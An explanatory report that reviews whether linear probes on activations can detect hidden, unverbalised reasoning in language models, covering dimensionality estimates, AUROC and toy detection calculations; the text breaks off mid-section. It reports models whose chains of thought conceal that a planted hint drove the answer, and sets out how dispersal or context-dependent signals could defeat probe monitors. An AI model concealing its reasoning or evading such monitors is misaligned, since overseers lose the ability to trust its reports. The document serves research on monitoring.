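# Can probes detect hidden reasoning because reasoning representations are low-dimensional?

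## What are hidden reasoning, probes and low-dimensional representations?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, and this text is called their chain of thought. A person or a second model, called a chain-of-thought monitor, can read it for signs of unwanted behaviour. But the text can leave out things that shaped the answer, so some researchers examine the numbers the model computes to produce each token. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers, without changing the model itself. Other researchers have measured in how many independent ways the numbers vary while a model reasons, and they often find only a few. Whether this is why probes work is a separate question, and the answer is not obvious.

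### A hint that the text never mentions

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, a multiple-choice question from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions. The model chose option A. When they added an XML tag that marked B as correct, the model chose B, and its chain of thought argued for B without mentioning the tag. They gave the whole exchange, including the tag, to a monitor, GPT-5-nano (a small OpenAI model), which wrongly judged that the hint had not driven the answer. A probe on Qwen's internal numbers scored the response 0.954, where 1 was the target value for answers that a hint had changed. The example only illustrates the method, so it doesn't show how often monitors miss such cases or how often probes catch them.

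The evidence that the tag mattered comes from comparing the two runs. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) counts a model as relying on a hint if its answer matches the hint when the hint is present and differs from it when the hint is absent. If Qwen had chosen B both times, its agreement with the tag would not have shown that the tag affected its answer. The comparison does not show how the tag affected the answer, though. *Thought Branches* (2025) sets out several possibilities. A hint might induce plainly illogical reasoning, or it might act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, mostly unstated.

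### Omission, deception and reasoning without words

Hidden reasoning is computation that shapes the output but is missing from the chain of thought or misstated in it. When the text omits the computation, as in the Qwen case, it is called unverbalised reasoning, whether or not anyone is deceived. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt contained the hint "the answer is 4". Analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 leads to 4. Hidden reasoning can also occur without a hint, and it can be harmless. For example, a model can write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 in the next step without mentioning the change.

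In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that when a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Researchers disagree about whether leaving out the hint is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning it.

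Calling reasoning deceptive requires separate evidence that the model represents the truth while its text conceals or contradicts it. A model whose text leaves out a tag is not necessarily hiding it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) comes closer to testing for deception. Its experiments insert an instruction into the model's own reasoning to leave a name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some instructions come with a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted the name) and others with a declared hatred of humans. The experiments then test whether the model discloses this influence. Disclosing the mild reason but concealing the hateful one would look much more like deception than disclosing neither.

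In a latent chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps are continuous vectors instead of written words. Ferreira and colleagues explain that during these steps the model does not pick a word, but uses the vector from its last layer as the input to the next step. After a few of these steps, it returns to producing text. One of their problems asks how long a man who writes 20 pages a day will need to write three books of 400 pages each. The model with a written chain of thought produces 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 ÷ 20 = 60, then the answer, while the latent models produce only the answer. This leaves a text monitor with no reasoning to read, though some designs partly remedy this. SIM-CoT, for example, trains an additional decoder to reconstruct a written step from each vector.

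A probe could in principle serve in all of these situations, since it works on vectors and has no need of words.

### What a probe reads, and how well

Language models of the usual kind are stacks of layers. For each token the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update as

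h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small network that works on the current token alone. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. In the models that *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) examined, an activation has between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is one line in this space. A subspace is the flat region that several directions span. For example, two directions span a plane.

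A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can fit to such points. Someone first collects activations and labels them, say with 1 if a hint changed the answer and 0 if the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. The probe has one weight for each coordinate, and its score for an activation x is

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training chooses the weights (and the constant b) that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their linear probes with ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training examples. The researchers drew the test questions from a separate pool so that a probe could not do well by memorising questions. Labelling requires running every question both with and without the hint, but the trained probe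 needs only an activation from the hinted run.

The last part of a probe is a threshold. For example, a toy probe with weights 2 and −1 and no constant gives an activation of (0.9, 0.3) a score of 1.5, so it flags the activation if the threshold is 1. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the threshold sets a boundary perpendicular to it that divides the space in two.

The Qwen example used a nonlinear probe, which compares a new activation with the training examples using a distance that gives more weight to the directions that best separate the labels. When such a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the labels, but that information need not lie along a single direction.

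The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose three hint-driven responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two other responses score 0.5 and 0.2. The hint-driven response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the calculation doesn't involve a threshold, the AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors but a rather poor guide to using one, which requires choosing a threshold.

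Anyone who wants to use a probe will care more about recall at a fixed false-positive rate than about AUROC. This recall is the share of positive cases that score above a threshold set so that only, say, 1% of negative cases exceed it. Detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on this measure. A detector that scores half of the positives above every negative and the other half no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.75, and it catches about half of the positives at a 1% false-positive rate. A detector whose scores for positives and negatives follow two bell curves of equal width can also have an AUROC of 0.75, but it catches only about 9% at that rate. Detection is harder still when positives are rare. If one response in a thousand is positive, 100,000 responses contain 100 positives, and a 1% false-positive rate produces 999 false alarms.

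### Two ways to count dimensions

"Low-dimensional" can mean two things, and much of the argument about probes depends on keeping them apart.

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed locally to specify a position within it, even if the set is curved. A winding road has intrinsic dimension 1, because the distance travelled along it fixes a position. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations from the distances between nearest neighbours. For each point, it divides the distance to the 20th nearest neighbour by the distance to each of the 19 nearer ones, then takes the logarithm of each ratio. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms over all points. This works because the number of neighbours within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power of the dimension.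 When the dimension is high, most of the 20 neighbours are therefore almost as far away as the 20th, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are small, and the estimate is large.

Effective linear dimension is the number of straight directions that carry most of the variance of a set of points. To find it one computes the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues give the variance along a set of perpendicular directions, beginning with the direction of greatest spread. A common way to turn the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … into one number is the participation ratio:

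PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If three eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the three are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because the variance is spread unevenly across the three directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) calls the ratio a soft count of the non-zero eigenvalues, since a tiny additional eigenvalue barely changes it. The paper cites earlier work in which a number of leading directions equal to the ratio typically explained 70–80% of the variance.

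They also show that the ordinary estimate is biased when data are scarce. Under some simplifying assumptions,

1/(estimated PR) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of neurons) + 1/(true PR)

With 100 inputs, 4,096 neurons and a true dimensionality of 100, the estimate is about 49. A small experiment can therefore make a representation look about half as complex as it is, which could lead researchers to overstate how compact reasoning is.

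The two counts differ for a helix, the shape of a spring. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because the distance along the wire fixes any point on it. But its points have coordinates (cos t, sin t, ct) for some nonzero constant c, so they span three linear dimensions. If the spring has many turns and equal variance along all three axes, the participation ratio is very close to 3. Stretching the spring until the variance is 10 along its length and 0.5 in each sideways direction lowers the ratio to 121/100.5, or about 1.2, although the wire still winds. A property that depended only on the angle around the spring would then lie in directions that hardly affect the ratio.

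Shapes like this occur in real models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers on a generalised helix. A plain helix needs one linear function of the number and two periodic ones. Their fullest fit used four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), so it needed nine functions for a single number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of the characters in a line of text to determine where the line should break. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve, again of intrinsic dimension 1, with 95% of its variance in six directions. A linear probe nonetheless predicted the count very well (R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect). Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model stores the count along one line.

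### The two questions

Measurements suggest that reasoning representations have low intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports intrinsic dimensions of roughly 5 to 38, and *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) finds that intrinsic dimension falls through the layers while the model's fixed vocabulary vectors stay close to full dimension. This compactness could make hidden reasoning easier for a simple classifier to find, but a linear probe works with straight directions, and a curved surface with low intrinsic dimension can span many of them.

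If developers train a model, or choose among several, in a way that favours low probe scores, a signal that lay along a few directions might spread across many. This report calls that change dispersal, and it might make the signal harder for a simple probe to detect. The demands of the task alone may not prevent it. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained small networks to predict the result of moving through a simple environment. The networks learned compact representations when the training data included long moves, but not when it contained only short ones, even though the solution learned from long moves would also have worked for short ones. The study used no probes, and its networks were far simpler than a language model, so the result bears only on whether a task forces representations to be compact.

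## How few dimensions does reasoning occupy?

Depending on the study, a reasoning model uses fewer than ten dimensions, 40 dimensions for half of its variation, or apparently just one. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Some give the intrinsic dimension of the model's activations or count straight directions in them. Others describe the changes that training makes to the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes its activations.

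### The path of a single response

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma and colleagues tested open-weight models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used questions from the "Other" section of MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. They stored the activation in every layer for each token a model produced, so each response formed a path in each layer, with one point per token, up to a limit of 15,000. The intrinsic dimension of these paths fell from layer to layer and then levelled off, often below ten.

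Their estimator uses each point's 20 nearest neighbours. To get more measurements from this small neighbourhood than the simple formula based on distance ratios does, it also uses the distances between neighbours and adds a mirror image of each neighbour on the far side of the central point. The researchers averaged the results over all the points on a path and then combined them across prompts.

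They contrast the low values with the near-full dimension of each model's vocabulary vectors, and conclude that the compactness arises during reasoning and is not a limit of the space. But a vocabulary covers every subject that a model can write about, while a path covers only one answer to one question. Any single text would presumably occupy a smaller region than the whole vocabulary, whether or not it contained any reasoning. When they sorted the questions into 13 types and added the types one at a time, the estimated dimension rose as the questions became more varied, so the estimate partly reflects the variety of the sample.

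As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the questions with weakly structured prompts, and the stable, compact paths did not appear. This is their best evidence that the effect has something to do with reasoning. They also shuffled the order of the tokens in each path and report that this, too, failed to reproduce the compact structure. That result is harder to interpret, because the estimator uses only the positions of the points, which don't change when stored points are reordered. Shuffling could have changed the estimate only if the researchers shuffled the text and ran the model again.

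Low dimension did not make a model good at reasoning, either. Models with lower-dimensional paths did not consistently get higher benchmark scores, and some did worse. Ma and colleagues got a much better match from a score that combines three quantities:

H = log(D_vocabulary) × V / exp(0.1 × D_path)

The two D terms are the intrinsic dimensions of the vocabulary vectors and of the response paths. V, which they call information volume, measures how widely a path spreads in the space. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the path along perpendicular directions and d is the number of coordinates, then

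V = ½ [log(1 + dλ₁) + log(1 + dλ₂) + …]

The rank correlation between H and benchmark scores exceeded 0.9 on every benchmark they tried.

V rose through the layers while intrinsic dimension fell. A path can be locally simple and still wind through many directions, as the helix does. But V also rises if every activation gets larger, which leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged, so the increase doesn't establish that the paths in later layers spread over more directions.

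It is also unsettled whether dimension keeps falling with depth. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* found that it dips in the middle layers, using activations from 50 grade-school maths problems with at most 30 tokens each. In roughly the same layers, a probe trained on word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" was better at recognising the same pattern in unrelated words ("oil pig pig oil"), while the words became harder to identify. This suggests that the compact representations keep the rule and lose some of the wording. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks* (2026) compared reasoning steps instead of layers, and reports that intrinsic dimension stays constant between them.

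### Do the estimates run low?

Nearest-neighbour estimates are known to be inaccurate when points are scarce, so a figure below ten may be unreliable. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested two common estimators on 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension. Both gave values well below the true dimension, and the error grew as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours did not remove the error, and the number of coordinates in the surrounding space made little difference.

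One cause is that the usual formula assumes a point has neighbours on all sides. Points near the edge of a ball do not, and in high dimensions nearly all points are near the edge. The outer tenth of the radius contains about 47% of the volume of a 6-dimensional ball and 99.5% of the volume of a 50-dimensional ball.

The more elaborate estimator that Ma and colleagues used has a similar problem. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) found that it significantly underestimated the dimension of evenly filled cubes and bell-shaped clouds of points, and that estimates could depend strongly on how many points there were.

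But in tests reported in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), errors shrank towards zero as the samples grew, and one of the estimators that had underestimated the dimension of the balls did well even with few points. The estimates can also be too high. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) used 2,500 points from each of two curved shapes of dimension 6. With large neighbourhoods, the same estimators overestimated the dimension of one shape and underestimated that of the other. *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020) explains that, in general, small samples lower the estimates and curvature raises them.

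These tests used points scattered over a shape, but a response's activations form a path in which each point depends on the one before. If activations change little from one token to the next, many of a point's nearest neighbours will be the tokens just before and after it. The estimate then drifts towards 1, the dimension of the path, even if many responses together would fill a much larger region. This is a realistic concern, because *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) found that changes from token to token are mostly small, while changes from sentence to sentence are orders of magnitude larger. The problem is worse for short responses. In a response of 100 tokens, 20 neighbours make up a fifth of the path, which is too much of it to count as local.

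This bias is probably not large enough to overturn the basic finding of low dimensionality. By a rough calculation, 500 independent points drawn from a 2,000-dimensional normal distribution would still give an estimate well over 100 with the simple formula. But the bias could easily hide the difference between 8 dimensions and 20, and dependence between neighbouring tokens could hide more. The bias also makes the result for vocabulary vectors rather puzzling, since an estimator that runs low should not return nearly the full dimension of a very large space. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) also warns that the measure may reflect artefacts of specific model families or datasets.

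### Forty directions and the other half

Carson and Reisizadeh recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The first 40 directions captured about half of the total variance.

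Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 directions to keep the calculations manageable in their mathematical model of how reasoning moves from sentence to sentence. They did not measure 40 as the dimension of reasoning, and they say explicitly that reasoning need not be confined to those directions. Their result also doesn't determine the participation ratio. The first 40 directions hold half the variance, so in a space of 2,048 coordinates the ratio could be anything from about 4, if one direction holds nearly all of that half, to about 157, if the first 40 share their half equally and the other directions share theirs equally.

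The share also depends on the data. In another experiment, the researchers gave two models prompts designed to lead them to believe misinformation on twelve themes, such as health and conspiracy theories, and 40 directions captured about 87% of the variance. Activations seem to occupy fewer dimensions when the prompts cover a narrower range of subjects, as in Ma and colleagues' work.

The paper also describes its analysis inconsistently. The main text applies it to the activations, while an appendix applies it to the changes between sentences. The appendix also gives 0.50 as the relative size of what remains after accounting for 40 directions, but its formula takes a square root and would give about 0.71.

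In a model with 2,048 coordinates, the other half of the variance is spread over 2,008 directions, which average 0.025% each, compared with 1.25% for the first 40. Some of it may be noise. Carson and Reisizadeh tried to predict each activation from the one before, and their model explained 74% of the variation when its predicted changes stayed within the 40 directions but only 60% when it used the whole space. They attribute the drop to overfitting or noise, but overfitting alone could explain it. Predicting in the full space requires fitting a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, compared with 1,600 for the 40 directions, and there were only about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps to learn from. The extra directions could therefore carry useful information and still make the predictions worse.

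The directions with the most variance are also probably not the ones that carry the reasoning. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write out 30 logical structures, each with 8 to 16 steps, on 20 topics and in four languages. They then recorded the final-layer activations of several small models as the models read these arguments. In Qwen3 0.6B, arguments in the same language had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means that two vectors point the same way). Arguments with the same logic but different topics and languages averaged 0.26.

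The logic showed up more clearly in how the activations changed from step to step. Zhou and colleagues call these changes velocity, and its similarity was 0.17 for shared logic and 0.07 or 0.08 for shared topic or language. They also measured how sharply the path bends, as 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three points on it. For this measure, the correlation was 0.53 for shared logic and at most 0.13 for shared topic or language. Shuffling the steps removed nearly all of the similarity in velocity and bending, but left the similarity of the activations themselves almost intact.

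A velocity similarity of 0.17 is still small, and the models were reading arguments, not producing them. Zhou and colleagues also assumed a low-dimensional surface, based on earlier work, rather than measuring the dimension. But their result suggests that a count of high-variance directions may mostly reflect differences in language and subject matter.

### A small part that carries deliberate reasoning

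Researchers at Anthropic have looked for the parts of a model's activity that matter for deliberate reasoning by measuring their effects rather than their variance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. It averages an activation's causal effect on later outputs over many contexts to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026) explains. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for report and reasoning. In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026)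 place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

The J-space appears to be small. Apolo, a company that summarized the paper on its blog, puts it at "just a few percent of the variance" in the activations. This secondhand figure deserves some caution, but it fits Anthropic's description of these representations as smaller in magnitude than others. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still interacted normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar mostly did not depend on the J-space.

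If that holds in other models, an analysis that keeps only the first half of the variance could discard much of what matters for reasoning. Compressing activations by variance before training a probe would then be risky when looking for hidden reasoning. But the share of variance doesn't determine the number of dimensions, because a few percent could come from a handful of directions or from a thousand with very little variance each.

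### Why rank 1 is not one dimension

The most striking claims of simplicity concern weights. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and adjusts its weights to make such answers more likely. A model's weights form many matrices. For each one, Cai and colleagues subtracted the old version from the new version and split the difference into simple parts, starting with the largest:

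ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is a matrix of rank 1. For an input x, the first part adds σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ to the output, so it measures the input along one direction, v₁, and changes the output along one direction, u₁. The researchers kept only this part for each matrix, scaled it up to the overall size of the full change, and added it to the original model. On average, this recovered 99.17% of the fully trained model's reasoning ability.

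The abstract describes this as recovering over 99% of the gains from training. However, the paper's measure divides the rebuilt model's accuracy by the trained model's accuracy without first subtracting the original model's accuracy from both, which gives a higher figure than the share of the gains recovered. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the rebuilt model gets 79.2%. Its relative accuracy is 99%, but it has recovered 96% of the gain. The original model would score 75% on the same measure without any update.

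Cai and colleagues also tested the parts one at a time. The first did best and was enough to get most of the benefit, but several others with large values of σ also improved reasoning substantially. In models trained by supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers) or by distillation (learning to imitate another model), they found changes ten to a hundred times larger, and recovering the gains took many more parts.

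Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, limited the rank of the weight changes before training instead of reducing it afterwards. They trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1. They froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, which adds one rank-1 matrix to each weight matrix. The adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

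The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. The percentages here are calculated after subtracting the original model's score. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, accuracy was 83.4% for the original model, 91.0% with the adapter and 92.2% with full fine-tuning. The 73% comes from the AIME 2024 maths competition, where the scores were 23.3%, 50.0% and 60.0%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved three fewer with the adapter than with full fine-tuning.

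This was training by imitation, for which Cai and colleagues found that rank 1 was not enough. The results are compatible because training with a rank limit can find a solution that fits within it. Without a limit, nothing keeps the changes simple, so reducing their rank afterwards loses a lot.

Still, neither result shows that reasoning needs only one dimension. "Rank 1" describes the change to each weight matrix, and Ward and colleagues adapted seven matrices in each of Qwen-2.5-32B's 64 layers (four in the attention step and three in the feed-forward network that follows it). The adapter therefore has 448 components, each of which produces its own number at every token. Two of the seven matrices in each layer write directly into the residual stream, so the adapter can directly change the stream along as many as 128 directions. The other five change what the model computes from its inputs,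 and nonlinear steps can spread those changes over even more directions.

To find out what the 448 numbers encode, Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. After they removed the entries that never became active, about 2,000 remained. Many responded to recognisable things, such as mathematical operators or hesitation words like "Hmm". According to an automated rating, 62% of the entries had one clear meaning, compared with 22% of the adapter's own components. The researchers set the dictionary's maximum size, so 2,000 is not a count of dimensions either, but the adapter encodes too many things to be one-dimensional.

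A more basic problem with using a weight change to measure reasoning is that the original weights still account for nearly all of the computation. A small change may just make the model use abilities it already had. In that case, the size of the change indicates how easily training can bring out the reasoning, but very little about how many dimensions the reasoning occupies while the model is doing it.

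### Directions for particular kinds of reasoning

Some researchers have asked the narrower question of whether particular steps or habits in reasoning have their own directions. They can test this with a steering vector, a direction they add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025) in which steering vectors shape how reasoning models think.

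Ward and colleagues tried steering the model with their adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. They saw a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the usual steering strength, when the model tended to write "Wait" and go back over its work. The directions may be related to backtracking, or the model may simply backtrack when it is badly disturbed.

The most detailed evidence on separate steps comes from Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They divided chains of thought on math problems into passages and had GPT-5 label each with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. They then trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, and tested them on held-out passages.

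The probes could easily tell the operations apart, with an average AUROC of 0.937 for Qwen3-8B. A classifier that used only the words of each passage scored 0.849, and one that used only the passage's position in the response scored 0.718. The activations therefore contain information about the operation that word counts miss. Some of this information came from the model's earlier reasoning, since the signal for the coming operation weakened when the researchers stopped the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it. In responses with wrong final answers, the probes still scored 0.955 on passages that contained a factual error, compared with 0.971 on similar passages without one.

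The labels are imperfect. Seven people checked a sample of 84 passages, and GPT-5 agreed with the majority label on 64 of them.

The main analysis by Jeong and colleagues uses seven dimensions because of its method, linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate the average activations of labelled groups. Two averages lie on a line, three lie on a plane at most, and eight span at most seven dimensions. With twelve labels, the same method could have used eleven. When Jeong and colleagues skipped this step and kept 128 principal components instead, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was practically the same, at 0.938. The reasoning operations are therefore separable, but the study doesn't estimate how many dimensions they need.

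### What nobody has counted

All of these studies describe how activations or weights vary, and none compares hidden reasoning with open reasoning. Ma and colleagues measured the paths of ordinary responses. Jeong and colleagues took their labels from the written text, so reasoning that the text omits could not be labelled. The J-space work comes closest to addressing hidden reasoning, because the researchers found that the J-space can carry the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. But they define the J-space by what a model is ready to put into words, so hidden reasoning that a model could not easily verbalise might lie outside it.

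A probe for hidden reasoning depends on how activations differ between responses that hide the reasoning and responses that disclose it. Suppose a hint changes a model's answer in two sets of responses, but the chain of thought admits this in only one set. The activations of the two sets might differ along a single direction even if reasoning as a whole took up hundreds, or in a way that no single direction captures even if the intrinsic dimension of reasoning were only five.

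To measure how many dimensions that difference occupies, one could train a probe, remove the direction it uses from the activations, and train another, repeating until the probes do no better than chance. The number of rounds would give a rough count of the directions that a linear probe could use to tell the two groups apart. Linear discriminant analysis would not work for this because it always returns one dimension when there are only two groups.

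## Does a low-dimensional representation have to be easy to read?

The argument that compact reasoning makes hidden reasoning detectable needs five premises:

1. While a model reasons, its activations occupy few dimensions.
2. They also occupy few dimensions when the reasoning is hidden.
3. Within those dimensions, hidden and open reasoning produce different activations.
4. The difference is linear and stays the same from one context to another.
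5. Someone has labelled examples of both kinds to train a probe on.

If all five premises hold, a linear probe should work. Measurements of dimension support the first premise. They also make the second plausible, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of reasoning, but nobody has measured hidden reasoning separately. They are not evidence for or against the other three. For example, a model might use a hint in the same way in two responses but mention it in only one. The activations during the reasoning could then be identical, however few dimensions they occupied.

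Some simple calculations show how much each premise matters. Suppose the activations for open reasoning are scattered around a centre with normally distributed noise of size 1 in every direction, and hidden reasoning moves the centre by a vector of length 5. Let d′ be the shift along the probe's direction divided by the noise. If we draw one positive and one negative case at random, the gap between their scores averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so

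AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A probe that points along the shift has a d′ of 5 and an AUROC of 0.9998. At a 1% false-positive rate it catches 99.6% of the positives.

### Spreading the shift over many coordinates

Suppose first that the same shift is spread evenly across k coordinates in every example, so that each one moves by only 5/√k. If k is 2,500, each coordinate moves by 0.1, a tenth of the noise, and a probe that reads one of them has an AUROC of 0.53. A probe that adds up all k coordinates has a total shift of k × 5/√k = 5√k. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, so the noise grows only to √k. The ratio of shift to noise is still 5, so the AUROC is still 0.9998.

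Hidden reasoning doesn't need to be concentrated in a few coordinates for a linear probe to find it, because a shift across thousands of coordinates is still one direction in activation space. Spreading the reasoning across more coordinates would also do little harm to a probe retrained on plenty of labels if the new pattern were the same in every example.

### A different direction in each context

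A single linear probe works less well if hidden reasoning looks different in different contexts. Suppose there are k equally common contexts, such as maths, medicine and coding, and the shift of length 5 has a different direction in each, perpendicular to all the others. The best single linear probe points along the average of these directions, so in any one context it measures a shift of only 5/√k.

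| Number of contexts | AUROC of one pooled probe | Positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 57% |
| 25 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 3% |

With 25 contexts, the shifts occupy 25 dimensions, which is less than half a percent of the space in a model with 5,120 coordinates. Most people would call that low-dimensional, but the pooled probe still misses nine in ten positives.

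Someone who knew all 25 directions could score each activation along every one of them and take the highest score, which would bring the AUROC back up to about 0.997. Each negative case would then have 25 chances to score high by luck, so the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 2.33 to 3.35, but the detector would still catch about 95% of the positives. However, this detector is not a linear probe, and it would do no better than chance in a 26th context with its own direction.

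A linear probe can fail even when the representation is one-dimensional. Suppose hidden reasoning moves activations by +5 along a line in half of the contexts and by −5 in the other half. Any linear probe that scores hidden reasoning higher in the first half will score it lower in the second, so its AUROC over both halves is 0.5.

The contexts don't need to agree perfectly, however. If the directions for any two contexts have a cosine similarity of ρ, the pooled probe has

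d′ = 5√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k]

With 25 contexts and a similarity of 0.25, the AUROC is 0.97 instead of 0.76. With 100 contexts, it is still 0.96. A modest component shared by all contexts therefore greatly improves a probe trained on many of them.

Probes for truth and lying suggest that directions in real models are partly consistent across contexts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five types of truth, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on them, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. In *Rift* (2026), a lie probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.0 when trained on one subject, such as geography, and tested on another, but it may have detected the template that all the lies shared rather than lying itself. *Probe Generalization as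 Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) suggests that earlier findings of single directions for truth and for refusal may also reflect correlations that hold only in some contexts.

### How many labels compactness saves

Now suppose the shift is the same everywhere but nobody knows its direction. A simple way to estimate it is to average the activations in each class and subtract one average from the other. With 100 labelled examples per class, the error in each coordinate of the result has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02. That is small, but it adds up. In 5,120 dimensions, the squared length of the error is about 102, compared with 25 for the true shift. The estimated direction is mostly error, and

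d′ ≈ 25/√(25 + 102.4) ≈ 2.2

The AUROC is about 0.94. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe catches about 46% of the positives.

If the researchers know beforehand that the shift lies in a particular 10-dimensional subspace, they can ignore everything outside it. The squared length of the error then falls to 0.2, and the AUROC returns to 0.9998. Ten examples per class are enough for an AUROC of 0.9997 when they know the subspace, while 1,000 per class give 0.9985 when they don't.

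So compactness mainly reduces the number of labels a probe needs. This can matter a good deal, since each hint-based label takes two runs of the model. But consistency across contexts matters more, because in the example with 25 separate directions, a single linear probe could not exceed 0.76 with any number of labels.

The reduction in labels needed also depends on choosing a subspace that contains the shift. If all activations lay exactly in one flat 10-dimensional subspace, the shift would lie there too, because the difference between two points in a flat subspace stays inside it. But Carson and Reisizadeh's 40 directions left out half of the variance, and the shift could be in that half. Low intrinsic dimension helps even less, because it doesn't confine the activations to a small flat subspace. If the chosen subspace contains only 4% of the shift's squared length, d′ cannot exceed 1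 and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.76, however many labels there are.

Choosing directions by variance is risky for another reason. In real models the noise is not equal in every direction. If the shift is the vector δ and the noise has covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has

d′ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

A shift of 0.5 along a direction with noise of 0.1 is therefore as easy to detect as a shift of 5 with noise of 1. The directions with the least noise can be the best to probe, but variance-based compression discards them first.

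### A property that no linear probe can find

The calculations so far assume that hidden reasoning moves the centre of the activations. But a property can also change how far activations lie from their centre without moving the centre.

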